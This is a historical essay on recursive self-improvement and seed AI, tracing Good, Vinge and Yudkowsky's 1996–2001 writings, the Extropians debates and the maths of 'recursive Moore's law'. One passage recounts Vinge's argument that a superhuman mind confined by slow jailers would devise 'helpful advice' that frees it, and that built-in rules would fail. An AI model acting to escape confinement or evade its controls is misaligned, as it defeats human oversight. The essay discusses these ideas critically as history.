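# Recursive self-improvement and seed AI in Yudkowsky's writing, 1996 to 2001

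## The ideas available in 1996: Good's self-designing machine and Vinge's singularity

In recursive self-improvement, a system uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, and each gain makes it better able to achieve the next. A seed AI is a program that would start this process. It would begin below human level, understand its own source code and architecture, and redesign itself to become smarter. The term "seed AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence. Between 1996 and 2001 he tried to work out how to build such a program, how fast it would improve, and later, how to keep its goals intact while it rewrote itself.

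Two writers had described parts of this idea before Yudkowsky. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, described the self-improvement loop in 1965. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, supplied the word "singularity" and, in 1993, gave a range of dates for when it might happen.

People now use the two men's terms almost interchangeably, which makes the texts of this period harder to read. Good's "intelligence explosion" is a mechanism in which machines design better machines, which in turn design still better ones. Vinge's "Singularity" is an event, the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence, plus the claim that nobody beforehand can foresee what follows. By 1998 Yudkowsky was using Vinge's word for the event and a loop much like Good's to explain how it would come about. You can hold either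 idea without the other. An explosion might follow a predictable course, and a superhuman mind that never improved itself might still baffle everyone. According to the discussion site LessWrong, Yudkowsky later distinguished three schools: "event horizon" (Vinge), "intelligence explosion" (Good), and accelerating technological change (Ray Kurzweil).

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. The paper grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. He finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964, according to the author's note that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post, reproduces. Much of the paper concerns the brain and the nature of meaning. The part that everyone quotes is a single paragraph, and its argument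 goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make. He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction.

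The first two steps are hard to dispute, since one is a definition and the other is close to a truism. Strictly, they imply only that the machine is a better designer than its human makers. Since the machine is its makers' best work, it is natural to expect it to design something better still. But if each improvement takes far more effort than the last, a better designer may produce only a slightly better machine, and the gains could keep shrinking. Good writes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he offers no argument for this in the paragraph. Much of the later dispute over Yudkowsky's forecasts is about this step.

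Good also qualifies the corollary by saying that the machine is our last necessary invention only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is strange because people would get the method of control from the machine, which must already be docile to provide it. Good does not explain in that paragraph where the docility comes from.

Good had been blunter six years earlier, in an IBM research lecture. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) already used the word "explosion", and said that the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good thought the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings, so the idea that a machine's goals matter predates the 1990s. But he did not explain how to instil that aim, or why it should survive when the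 machine designs its successor, and the successor designs another.

Good remarked in the early 1960s that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with something much better. In his 1965 paper, he answered that a machine that refused to design a better one could still improve itself gradually. This is about as close as he came to the idea of a seed AI, a single system that changes itself, rather than a line of machines in which each builds the next, but he did not base his argument on it.

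Three other things are missing, and the later sections need all of them.

The first is a starting point below human level. Good's argument switches on when the machine already outthinks everybody. How a program with mediocre abilities might climb to that level by working on itself is a question that does not come up. (His 1959 threshold was looser, a machine "good enough" to design a better one, but he did not say how good that was.)

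Good uses "explosion" as a metaphor and doesn't estimate the time between one machine and the next or the size of each gain. The only number he gives is for when the process would start. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

Good sketches the first machine but gives no design for the loop in which machines design their successors. He expected the first machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he hoped to explain part of its behaviour with a "subassembly" theory, a modification of the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of neurons which repeatedly fire together come to act as a unit. He declined to speculate about later machines, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" That is a fair answer for someone writing about brains in 1964, but it leaves nearly all of the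 work to anyone who wants to write the program that does the redesigning.

### What Vinge added

Vinge, who taught in the mathematics department at San Diego State University, presented *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, better known as "The Coming Technological Singularity", in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly different version that winter. Vinge (1993) quotes Good's definition, his account of the intelligence explosion and his proviso, then goes beyond him in several ways.

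Good had described only a machine, but Vinge listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the human user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had improved at a steady pace for decades. Vinge used that trend to predict greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge was more specific and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

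Vinge argues by analogy with evolution that progress would speed up afterwards. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection can act, because the world has to try out every variant. Humans can run the trial in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far beyond us as we are beyond the lower animals, and their work would include creating still more intelligent minds on a still shorter time scale. This gives a reason for the speed of Good's loop, but not a rate. Vinge writes of a change "perhaps in the blink of an eye", wonders what happens "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event, and admits that he has only analogies to offer.

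Vinge's third addition was the claim that the future beyond this event can't be predicted, which is why he called it a singularity. Past that point, he wrote, "a new reality rules", and the models people now use to think about the future are no help. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had earlier recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in history. But Vinge took von Neumann to mean ordinary progress, while he himself considered the superhuman mind essential to the singularity. Vinge had first run into the problem as a novelist. When he and his colleagues tried to extrapolate, they kept hitting a wall they couldn't see past, and its distance shrank from millions of years to a few decades. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Elon University excerpts in its collection of predictions, he said that things are "completely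 unknowable beyond that point". Later in the decade, people disputed how literally to take this claim.

Vinge also wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He saw no reason to think people could use an ultraintelligent machine as a tool, since rabbits and chimpanzees cannot use people that way.

Vinge backed this up with arguments against the two obvious safeguards. One, which K. Eric Drexler, the theorist of molecular nanotechnology, had proposed, is to confine the machine and examine its output. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked up by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. At that ratio, a year for the prisoner lasts about half a minute for the jailers. Vinge called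 a human-level mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be different in kind, and he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

The other safeguard is to build rules into the machine, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would favour the machine without rules. He thought prohibition would also fail, because the economic and military advantage of each advance is so great that banning it merely ensures that someone else gets there first.

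I think the argument from competition depends on fewer assumptions than the one from the locked house. The locked-house argument shows that a fast mind could probably get out, but it assumes that the mind wants to, and a human reader supplies the motive without noticing. Neither Good nor Vinge worked out what a machine would want or why, and that question became central to Yudkowsky's work only at the end of this period.

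Vinge was not certain that any of this would happen. He cited Roger Penrose and John Searle, who had each argued against thinking machines, and described a workshop in August 1992 where participants disagreed about the computing power of the brain. Most accepted an estimate that hardware would match it in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, which could mean that the machines fell short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work behind it. In additions from 2003, which appear in the reprint *Technological Singularity*, he said he had missed the strongest objection, which was that we might have all the hardware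 we need and still fail to organise it into a superhuman mind because the software is too complex. The additions also contain the terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff", which are not in the 1993 text, for a fast and a slow passage to superhuman intelligence.

### How the ideas reached Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky was a teenager in 1996 and had no academic post or degree; he never attended college, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a mailing-list post of 7 September 1998, he recalled his first encounter with the Singularity two years earlier. He had grown up with *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, Ed Regis's book about scientists with plans for immortality and mind uploading, and daydreamed of exploring the galaxy and building his own planet. Then he borrowed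 Vinge's *True Names* from the library and read, on page 47, that history would reach "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. "A few months later" he published his first essay on the subject, *Staring into the Singularity*, and, by his own account, "got large chunks of it wrong".

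Yudkowsky was converted by a collection of Vinge's stories, which Baen had published in 1987, rather than by the 1993 NASA essay. This matters a little because the sentence on page 47 of the collection is about the failure of prediction, while the rabbits, the prisoner and the doubtful rules are in the essay, which he does not mention having read by 1996. He does recall being sure then that "the Powers will be ethical" ("Powers" is a word from Vinge's fiction for vastly superhuman minds), and that he would therefore survive and become one.

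Good does not appear in this account, or in other texts where one might expect him. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) introduces his subject as life after "Vernor Vinge's Singularity". Eleven days after the library story, in *Singularity debate: King James version*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the history of the idea as mock scripture, in which the Singularity first reveals itself to Vinge, "a mathematician". In June 2001, the opening pages of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) presented "recursive self-enhancement" as background to the whole problem, without crediting it to either man. The 1996 essay is poor evidence on this question because Yudkowsky kept revising it online, and a commenter on the LessWrong post *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications* could find no copy older than one updated in 2000.

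By 2010 the order of credit had reversed. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, opens with Good in 1965 and places Vinge among the "later authors" who renamed Good's idea.

On this evidence, Yudkowsky got these ideas through Vinge. None of these texts shows whether he also knew Good's paragraph in 1996, though he could have read most of it in Vinge's essay.

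Yudkowsky may also have encountered these ideas through his contact with the Extropians, a loose group of techno-optimists, mostly libertarian, who wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, including death. Much of the argument in the following sections took place on their mailing list, which the Extropy Institute ran. A member who joined in the 1990s recalled in CryptoCoinsNews that its topics included the politics of cryptography and moving minds from brains to other hardware.

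Widely circulated lists of famous Extropians warrant some caution. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* includes one, copied from Wikipedia, that runs from Julian Assange to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and does not distinguish people who argued there every week from occasional visitors. The economist Robin Hanson's page of fifteen posts from a single debate in September 1998 is better evidence. Its participants include Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney, the novelist Damien Broderick, Damien Sullivan, Michael Lorrey, Mitchell Porter, Yudkowsky, and Vinge himself (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Max More, a founder of the movement, adds the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the novelist Charles Stross in a recollection on Roots of Progress, though by that account Stross was mainly a reader who took ideas for his fiction. Yudkowsky, a teenager without a degree, could post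 to the list and get replies from Vinge, whose book had inspired him. However, he credits the library rather than the list for his ideas in 1996.

Vinge thought that improving human minds, with interfaces and networks, was very likely "a much easier road" to superhumanity than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He had hoped it would also be clearly safer, but concluded that it was not, because humans carry millions of years of deadly competition with them and a mind built from scratch might turn out more benign. By September 1998, in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky had come to favor AI because he thought it would be faster. He went through Vinge's fiction and found intelligence enhancement nearly everywhere, with Powers of pure AI only in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He wrote that enhancement makes for good stories but is a two-stage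 cycle, in which people have to invent the technology and the technology then has to improve the people, while an AI that works on itself needs only one stage. The surgical methods he had looked into also needed years of lead time and had to begin in infancy.

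## "Staring into the Singularity" (1996): the argument from doubling computer speeds

Yudkowsky announced his first essay to the Extropians list on 18 November 1996. In the announcement, *Sites* (1996), he described the essay as an attempt to "forcibly drive home" how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. People usually quote another part of the essay, a few lines of arithmetic in which computers match the human brain and then speed up their own development until, a few years later, their speed becomes infinite.

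The surviving text of the essay is a late revision, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, from May 2001. The best evidence for what the essay said in 1996 is a handful of mailing list posts in which Yudkowsky stated the argument or quoted his own page. For September 1998, the best evidence is a long passage that Robin Hanson copied into a post.

### From two years to infinity

The arithmetic appeared on the list two days before the announcement, during a dispute with Hanson. Yudkowsky had written that a smarter being is better at inventing still smarter beings, and "that's why everything goes to infinity". Hanson replied on 13 November that this depends on how the difficulty of getting smarter grows with intelligence, and that the difficulty might grow so fast that smarter beings would take longer over each step.

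On 16 November Yudkowsky answered with an argument that was supposed to make the question irrelevant. It starts from Moore's law, the observation by the Intel founder Gordon Moore that chips keep doubling in power at a regular interval. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Computing power doubles every two years.
2. The people doing the work think at a constant speed, so computing power really doubles every two years of researchers' work, or two "subjective" years.
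3. Once the researchers are themselves computers, doubling the speed of computers doubles the speed of the researchers.
4. The first doubling after that takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on.
5. The total is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years. Mathematicians call a point where a function goes to infinity a singularity, and Yudkowsky enjoyed the coincidence. The argument doesn't require anyone to become smarter. He wrote that "recursive Moore's Law" is all you need to outrun any task, "no matter *how* it scales up".

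Six weeks before Yudkowsky, Dan Clemmensen had cited Moore's law on the list as a reason to expect much faster change from any intelligence partly made of computers. Yudkowsky added that as computers got faster, the people making them would get faster too.

To date the Singularity, Yudkowsky needed to know when computers would match a brain. On 28 November he sent the list a copy of a letter to a technologist whom *Fortune* had interviewed about nanotechnology. In that letter, *Nanotechnology* (1996), he put the brain at 10^17 operations per second and current computers at 10^12, with speeds doubling every eighteen months. A factor of 100,000 is about 16.6 doublings, or 25 years, so computers would match the brain in late 2021. The endless series of doublings would then take three years instead of four, and he dated the Singularity to "approximately 2025".

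The predicted date depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power, and an error of a factor of ten in that estimate moves the date by five years. By September 1998 the essay predicted human-equivalent computers in around 2035. In 2005 the blogger Laurel Papworth, in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quoted an opening that gave 2021, followed by Yudkowsky's remark that he would personally "like to do it sooner".

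### The same argument with continuous upgrades

The figure of four years assumes, as in the series above, that the researchers work at the old speed for the whole of each doubling and then switch to machines twice as fast. The figure would change if they instead installed every small improvement as soon as they had it.

Let *s* be the speed of computers, with *s* = 1 when they match human researchers. Researchers who think at a constant speed produce ordinary exponential growth, ds/dt = ks. For a doubling time of two years, k is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per year. Researchers who run at speed *s* get through *s* years of work in each calendar year, so growth becomes proportional to the square of the speed:

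ds/dt = ks²

The solution is s = 1/(1 − kt), which goes to infinity at t = 1/k, or about 2.9 years. Speed first doubles after 1.44 years instead of 2 because the researchers speed up continuously. Each later doubling still takes half as long as the one before, so the total time shrinks in the same proportion, from 4 years to 2.9.

The literal infinity matters less than it seems to. In the four-year version, the computers are about a million times faster than at the start after the twentieth doubling, which comes two minutes before the end. A physical limit anywhere above that speed would hardly change the outcome. But the argument also requires the computers to design, manufacture and install the last ten of those twenty generations of hardware in a day and a half.

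Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the singularity as a forecast from technological trends, considered equations with this kind of finite end date in *SingularityisNear Appendix*. He preferred a weaker feedback, in which knowledge W grows in proportion to W × log W. Knowledge then eventually outgrows any exponential but never becomes infinite at a finite date. He wrote that infinite knowledge seemed hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and that the weaker curve matched the trends so far.

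### What happens if each doubling is harder

In step 2, Yudkowsky assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of work as the last. He thereby assumes an answer to Hanson's question of how fast the difficulty grows, though he thought he had made that question irrelevant.

If each doubling needs *r* times as much work as the one before, and the researchers are also twice as fast each time, then each doubling takes *r*/2 times as much calendar time as the previous one. The total time is 4/(2 − *r*) years if *r* is below 2, and infinite otherwise.

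| Work for each doubling, relative to the last (r) | Calendar years for successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 ... | Infinite after 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 ... | Infinite after 8 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 ... | Ordinary exponential growth |
| 4 | 2, 4, 8, 16 ... | Growth in a straight line |

Recursive Moore's law doesn't speed up progress if the work grows fast enough. If the work doubles each time computer speed doubles, computers that design computers make progress at the same rate people already did. If it more than doubles, progress slows down, even though the researchers keep getting faster.

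A January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy defends something near the bottom row. Over more than thirty years, computing capacity and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, while chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in a nearly straight line. (A player rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the time.) If designing machines is like chess, the rate of improvement might grow only as the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence at time T would then grow like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. In the terms used here, r would approach 4.

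The chess evidence is weaker than the graph suggests, because the Elo scale is logarithmic. Equal steps in rating multiply the odds of winning by the same factor, so a straight line in Elo is also exponential growth in the odds. Whether machine design shows diminishing returns depends on which scale matters for designing the next machine, and the chess evidence doesn't show which. The post acknowledges that nobody can know for sure, but puts the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion.

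Yudkowsky eventually came to treat Hanson's question as the main one. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he identified the key issue as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement a mind gets by putting its gains back into improving itself.

### The replies of November 1996

On 17 November Hanson objected that computer power does not equal smartness, and that Yudkowsky would need "a bit more detailed argument" to show that it doubles every two subjective years.

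William Kitchen, another list member, thought the point about smartness didn't apply, because the argument begins when computers are already as intelligent as human researchers, and from there speed alone is enough. That is a fair reply to the post of 16 November, which starts from the point when "computer researchers reach human equivalence". But it doesn't justify the date of 2025, which Yudkowsky worked out twelve days later from operations per second alone, because a computer with the brain's raw speed but no program for doing research would not start the process the argument describes.

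Kitchen agreed with Hanson about the two subjective years and explained why. The step assumes that the designers' effort stayed constant over each two-year period. But the designers had been getting help from their own products, such as layout tools, circuit simulators, compilers and even spreadsheets, and their numbers had grown considerably over the decades. The doubling every two years therefore came from increasing effort, and he saw no natural law behind it. He expected intelligent machines to produce a similar curve, with a constant but perhaps shorter doubling time.

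Eugene Leitl disputed the premise about hardware, writing on 18 November that computing was already in "the saturation zone". He said that memory bandwidth was hardly rising and that features such as branch prediction had made processors harder to program well. He expected a jump when massively parallel machines became mainstream, then a halt at the limits of photolithography, the process that prints circuits on silicon, until nanotechnology arrived. He also doubted that faster machines made their users faster. His home computer two generations earlier had started in about a second with a usable BASIC, while his Unix machine needed many layers of software before he could begin work on a problem.

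Leitl was wrong that progress had saturated, since chip density went on doubling for many years after 1996. His complaint about software is more interesting, because Yudkowsky's argument works only if doubling chip speed also doubles the researcher's output, and bloated programs can use up much of the added speed. Michael Lorrey, answering Hanson earlier the same day, had written that Moore's law was still on course, with a doubling time of eighteen months. That correction cuts the total from four years to three but doesn't change the reasoning.

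Hanson had already given a broader reason for doubt in September, before the arithmetic appeared. He argued that the computer industry has plenty of good ideas and that the big expense is "the grunge work of trying them out". In his view, the size of the world market for computers determines how much of that work gets done, and raw intelligence helps only a little in picking which ideas will succeed. He granted that artificial intelligences would improve their own hardware and software faster than people had, but he expected this to produce a higher growth rate without "a flash of super-accelerating growth".

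### Researchers, chips and factories

Hanson returned to the essay on 18 September 1998, in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*. He called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, and then tried to work out what it claimed. In the version he read, the argument was that once computers match humans, the stock of intelligence is the number of people plus the number of computers, and within ten years people are a negligible part of it. Hanson couldn't tell whose computing was supposed to determine the pace, so he tested two readings.

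If all of humanity counts, the historical record contradicts the theory. For most of history, the population grew enormously while computer hardware didn't improve at all. The population had also tripled since 1930 without changing the doubling time of computer speeds.

If only hardware researchers count, their number had risen over half a century, but the doubling time for computer speeds hadn't fallen to match. No one would expect to halve the doubling time next year by hiring twice as many of them. Yudkowsky asked whether anyone had figures on this.

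Two decades later, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, confirmed Hanson's factual claims. The paper measured research effort in the chip industry by dividing spending on research and development by the wages of skilled workers. By 2014, keeping up the two-year doubling took more than eighteen times as much effort as in the early 1970s. If the doubling time had shrunk in proportion to the effort, it would have dropped from two years to about forty days.

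But the same figures give an estimate of r that is too low to support Hanson's argument. The period from 1971 to 2014 contains about 21.5 two-year doublings. An eighteenfold rise spread evenly over them means each doubling took about 1.14 times as much effort as the last, which is far below 2. With r = 1.14, the endless series adds up to about 4.7 years instead of 4. So ideas about chips have been getting harder to find, but much more slowly than the researchers in Yudkowsky's scenario speed up.

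This probably understates his case in one respect. Eighteen times as many people get less done than one team working eighteen times as fast, because people duplicate each other's work and have to wait for each other's results. If the larger workforce did less than eighteen times the work, r was lower than 1.14.

More importantly, the estimate covers research effort but not the factories that make the chips, or the months a wafer spends being processed however fast its designers think. Suppose a two-year cycle consists of eighteen months of thinking and six months of building and physical testing. Faster thinking shortens only the eighteen months, so the doublings take 2 years, 1.25 years, 0.88 years and so on, but never less than six months. Computing power would eventually quadruple every year, which would be astonishing by historical standards, but it would grow exponentially and never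 reach infinity. This is close to what Hanson had predicted in 1996. Even a fixed delay of one day would eventually make the growth exponential, although by then it would be so fast that few people would care about the difference.

Damien Sullivan made a different objection the same day, in a post that Hanson included in his selection from the debate. The essay described existing progress as the work of "constant, unenhanced minds", but Sullivan pointed out that engineers use one chip to design a faster chip, which then helps to design the next. Chips had been improving themselves for years, with human help, and the result was exponential. He also thought it misleading to compare all human thought with all computation, since people spend most of their intelligence on seeing, speaking, surviving office politics and "the ability to toss crumpled paper into the wastebasket from odd angles".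 Engineers had handed over memory to paper and evaluation to computers, which freed their brains to come up with ideas. Sullivan thought the obvious next step was to hand over the ideas as well, but he saw no reason why the result would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

Yudkowsky's argument has a real difficulty, though not one that establishes Sullivan's conclusion. Human designers think at a constant speed, so each new generation of tools is twice as fast relative to them. Artificial designers would speed up along with their tools, so the tools would never become faster relative to them. The historical two-year doubling time therefore reflects a benefit that artificial researchers would lose.

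How much this matters depends on how much of the work the tools do. For example, if thinking and computing count equally, so that output is proportional to the square root of their product, then r rises from 1.14 to about 1.5 and the total is about eight years. The growth would stay exponential, as Sullivan expected, only if r reached 2, which would require the designers' own thinking to contribute almost nothing.

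In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky later tried to estimate how much computers help engineers design better chips. He asked how fast Intel's engineers would progress if they could use only computers from 1998, or if somebody gave them computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. He thought it "way off base" to expect progress with the older computers to drop to its 1998 level. On that view, computers help only a little, so the existing loop in which chips help produce better chips is weak, and putting the designer inside it would be a much bigger change than any earlier one. He admitted that he didn't work at Intel and couldn't answer the questions.

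### The withdrawal

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson the same day that the passage only introduced the idea of growth that feeds on itself, and was "not a technical argument" for it. He did not consider recursive Moore's law a plausible scenario. He saw no justification for assuming that the eighteen-month doubling would continue forever, or that artificial researchers would have exactly the same abilities and doubling time as human ones. Most importantly, he said, the scenario ignored nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence beyond speed.

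Yudkowsky's post of 16 November 1996 had sounded like a serious argument, but in a letter of 28 November he was already calling his own arguments "actually totally implausible". He thought they were too optimistic because a dish of bacteria doesn't outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think. In March 2000 the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* printed a letter in which he recalled that he and others had "half-seriously" speculated that the function goes to infinity. He complained that people had come to use "Singularity" for any graph that shoots upward, including a curve for world population that reaches infinity in 2029. He wanted to keep the word for Vinge's idea that minds smarter than ours will arrive and that we can't predict what follows. The lines about doubling were still at the top of his essay in 2001.

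In 1998 Yudkowsky kept a "least-case argument". He argued that anyone who accepts that the world would be unrecognisable to us in a million or a billion years already believes that a singularity is possible, and is only assuming that it will arrive at a comfortable speed. That assumption is based on the history of human progress, which stops being a guide once technology can improve the minds that produce technology. From then on, the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already gone. He added that anyone who works with positive feedback will tell you that it speeds things up and pushes them to "unreasonable" extremes.

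The point about the human record is a good one, and Hanson's figures about researchers don't answer it, because they describe what happens when the number of minds changes but the minds themselves stay the same. But positive feedback alone is not enough to imply an explosion. A savings account has positive feedback, as do the loop of chips Sullivan described and every row in the table above, including the one that ends in a straight line. With the doubling series withdrawn, Yudkowsky still needed a reason to think this particular feedback was strong.

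In the same post, he relied partly on other people's expertise. He had only "the good amateur's grasp" of nanotechnology and quantum computing, and took Drexler's word that fast physical technology was possible. He also planned to use such technology to get around the slow factories. For the rest, he relied on confidence in his own ability, and said he believed the Singularity would happen "because I, personally, think I can do it." With as much computing power as a human brain and a Manhattan Project to help him, he thought he could have an intelligence with transhuman technological and scientific abilities running within five years. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later.

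### Smarter thought and faster thought

He considered intelligence itself the missing factor closest to his own field. In the 1998 version of the essay, he called the doubling series "a fairly pessimistic projection" because it improved only speed, and he asked what would happen if the quality of thought improved too. Vinge had made the same distinction by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed, and Yudkowsky tried to explain what such a mind would lack.

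On 3 December 1996 Yudkowsky quoted his page's definition of smartness, which measures it by what a mind finds obvious at once, what it finds obvious only in hindsight, what it can understand, and what it can invent. He explained these in terms of "semantic primitives", the ideas a mind grasps in one go, and the structures it builds from them. In his account, a mind's primitives determine what it finds obvious in hindsight, and the ways they can fit together determine what it can understand at all.

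He compared the gap between understanding something and inventing it to the gap between P and NP in computer science. Roughly, P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those for which it can quickly check a proposed answer, much as a person can follow a proof they could never have found.

A faster mind with the same primitives has the same thoughts in less time, whereas a smarter mind has different primitives. Yudkowsky imagined what he called a "Perceptual Transcend", in which the structures of one generation become the primitives of the next. Everything that could previously be understood becomes obvious in retrospect, and everything that could previously be invented becomes obvious. Learning to read is similar on a small scale, because a reader who once put words together from their letters comes to see whole words. Yudkowsky wrote that a mind one Perceptual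 Transcend from now would take in all human knowledge in a single flash, as we take in a picture.

He thought this "fairly easy to engineer" with enough computing power, by automating whatever a human mind has to assemble step by step. He left open whether the new mind could also invent a further kind of structure on top of the new primitives. If it couldn't, it could still build the old kinds of structure out of much bigger pieces. At worst, all progress would be automatic, without conscious creativity, and "we can always go back to being mortal". He was unimpressed by the usual reply that any computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory, because a human brain would have to simulate such a mind for billions of years to follow it.

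This account makes the claim about quality much more definite than Vinge's example of the dog. It also makes quality depend on speed, because raw computing power turns structures into primitives. The comparison with P and NP works against Yudkowsky here. For the hardest problems in NP, every known method takes time that grows roughly exponentially with the size of the problem. If each extra element in an idea doubles the search needed to find it, a machine a million times faster can handle only about twenty more elements. Making everything inventable obvious could then require far more computing power than any series of doublings would provide before reaching a physical limit. Yudkowsky needed some shortcut around the search, but "automate it" describes the result without explaining how to achieve it.

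Yudkowsky was replying to a list member who wrote as Twirlip and suspected that intelligence might level off "at some universal point". He demanded the basis for this "unmodeled, unbacked claim" and argued that he at least had a model. He also admitted that he had invented Perceptual Transcends in "maybe thirty seconds", and assumed that superhuman minds would find something better.

Two years later Hanson gave the subject of quality one sentence, writing that it was not at all clear what Yudkowsky thought improvements in quality "scale as", so there wasn't much to discuss. Critics could show where the speed argument failed because it had an equation. Yudkowsky thought the argument from quality was more important, but in 1996 it had no equation. In September 1998 he posted a different model of self-improvement to the list to try to fill this gap.

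## "Coding a Transhuman AI" (1998): the first design for a seed AI

Yudkowsky took his new model of self-improvement from a design for a program that would improve itself. *Coding a Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998) described the program at the length of a short book, though he considered the text only half finished. He announced it to the Extropians list on 7 September under several titles, including "The Art of Seed AIs" and "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". Max More had questioned whether an AI with human abilities would soon have superhuman ones. Yudkowsky tried to write down every principle that affected the answer, then realised that the list should probably be its own page.

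In May 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) announced a new version, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, telling the list that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". Some of his clearest explanations of the design date from 1999 and 2000, so they may include ideas he didn't yet have in 1998.

### A program that starts below human level

Yudkowsky defined a seed AI on 24 November 1999, in reply to a list member who had dismissed talk of one becoming a "self aware nemesis of humanity". Yudkowsky wrote that he had invented the term. By his definition, it understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its architecture, meaning the way its parts divide up the work and fit together. It keeps redesigning itself until it reaches one of two points:

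1. It has reached the limits of the available hardware.
2. It is intelligent enough to create "rapid infrastructure", which for Yudkowsky meant nanotechnology.

The second point is a way past the first, since a machine that can build things molecule by molecule can build itself more hardware. Yudkowsky added that a seed AI needs self-awareness, but only in the sense of having a model of itself. He left aside whether it would have conscious experience.

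Under this definition, the program could start at any level of intelligence, but Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* that it would be "initially dumber than human". This is his main departure from Good, whose machine is smarter than its designers from the start. Yudkowsky therefore needed another reason to expect the program to improve on its programmers' work.

His reason was that a program could become better than people at working with source code long before it was better at most other things. He called source code "the ancestral savannah of computer-based intelligence". If this is right, the loop can start much earlier than Good's, with a single narrow skill. But the program has to be good enough at that skill to improve the rest of itself, including the parts for tasks that people still do better.

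In 2013, Yudkowsky credited Good with the thesis that a "sufficiently advanced" machine intelligence could build a smarter version of itself. That wording covers both starting points, so it obscures how different they are.

### Modules for particular domains

Yudkowsky proposed building the program from "domdules", short for domain modules, each handling one kind of subject matter. He thought a mistaken belief in "general reasoning" had for decades kept AI researchers from studying how minds think about particular domains.

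He used human vision as his example of how to do it properly. In the 1998 text, he credited the late neuroscientist David Marr with much of the progress on how a flat image becomes a three-dimensional model. Marr had described intermediate layers that extract increasingly high-level features and take "a lot of computer code" to imitate. When a reader quoted the passage back to him the following June, Yudkowsky replied that Marr had invented domdules before he did.

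A domdule would allow the AI to do four things in its domain: represent, notice, understand and invent. Yudkowsky shortened this to RNUI. One of his sample domains was cash-flow analysis, where the steps might go like this:

1. Represent: the module has data structures for accounts, payments and dates.
2. Notice: small routines called "codelets" attach simple facts to the data, for example that one payment is twice the usual size or that two always arrive together.
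3. Understand: the system connects these facts to causes and goals, and works out that the business runs short of cash each March because its largest customer pays in April.
4. Invent: given the goal of never running short, the system designs a new payment schedule.

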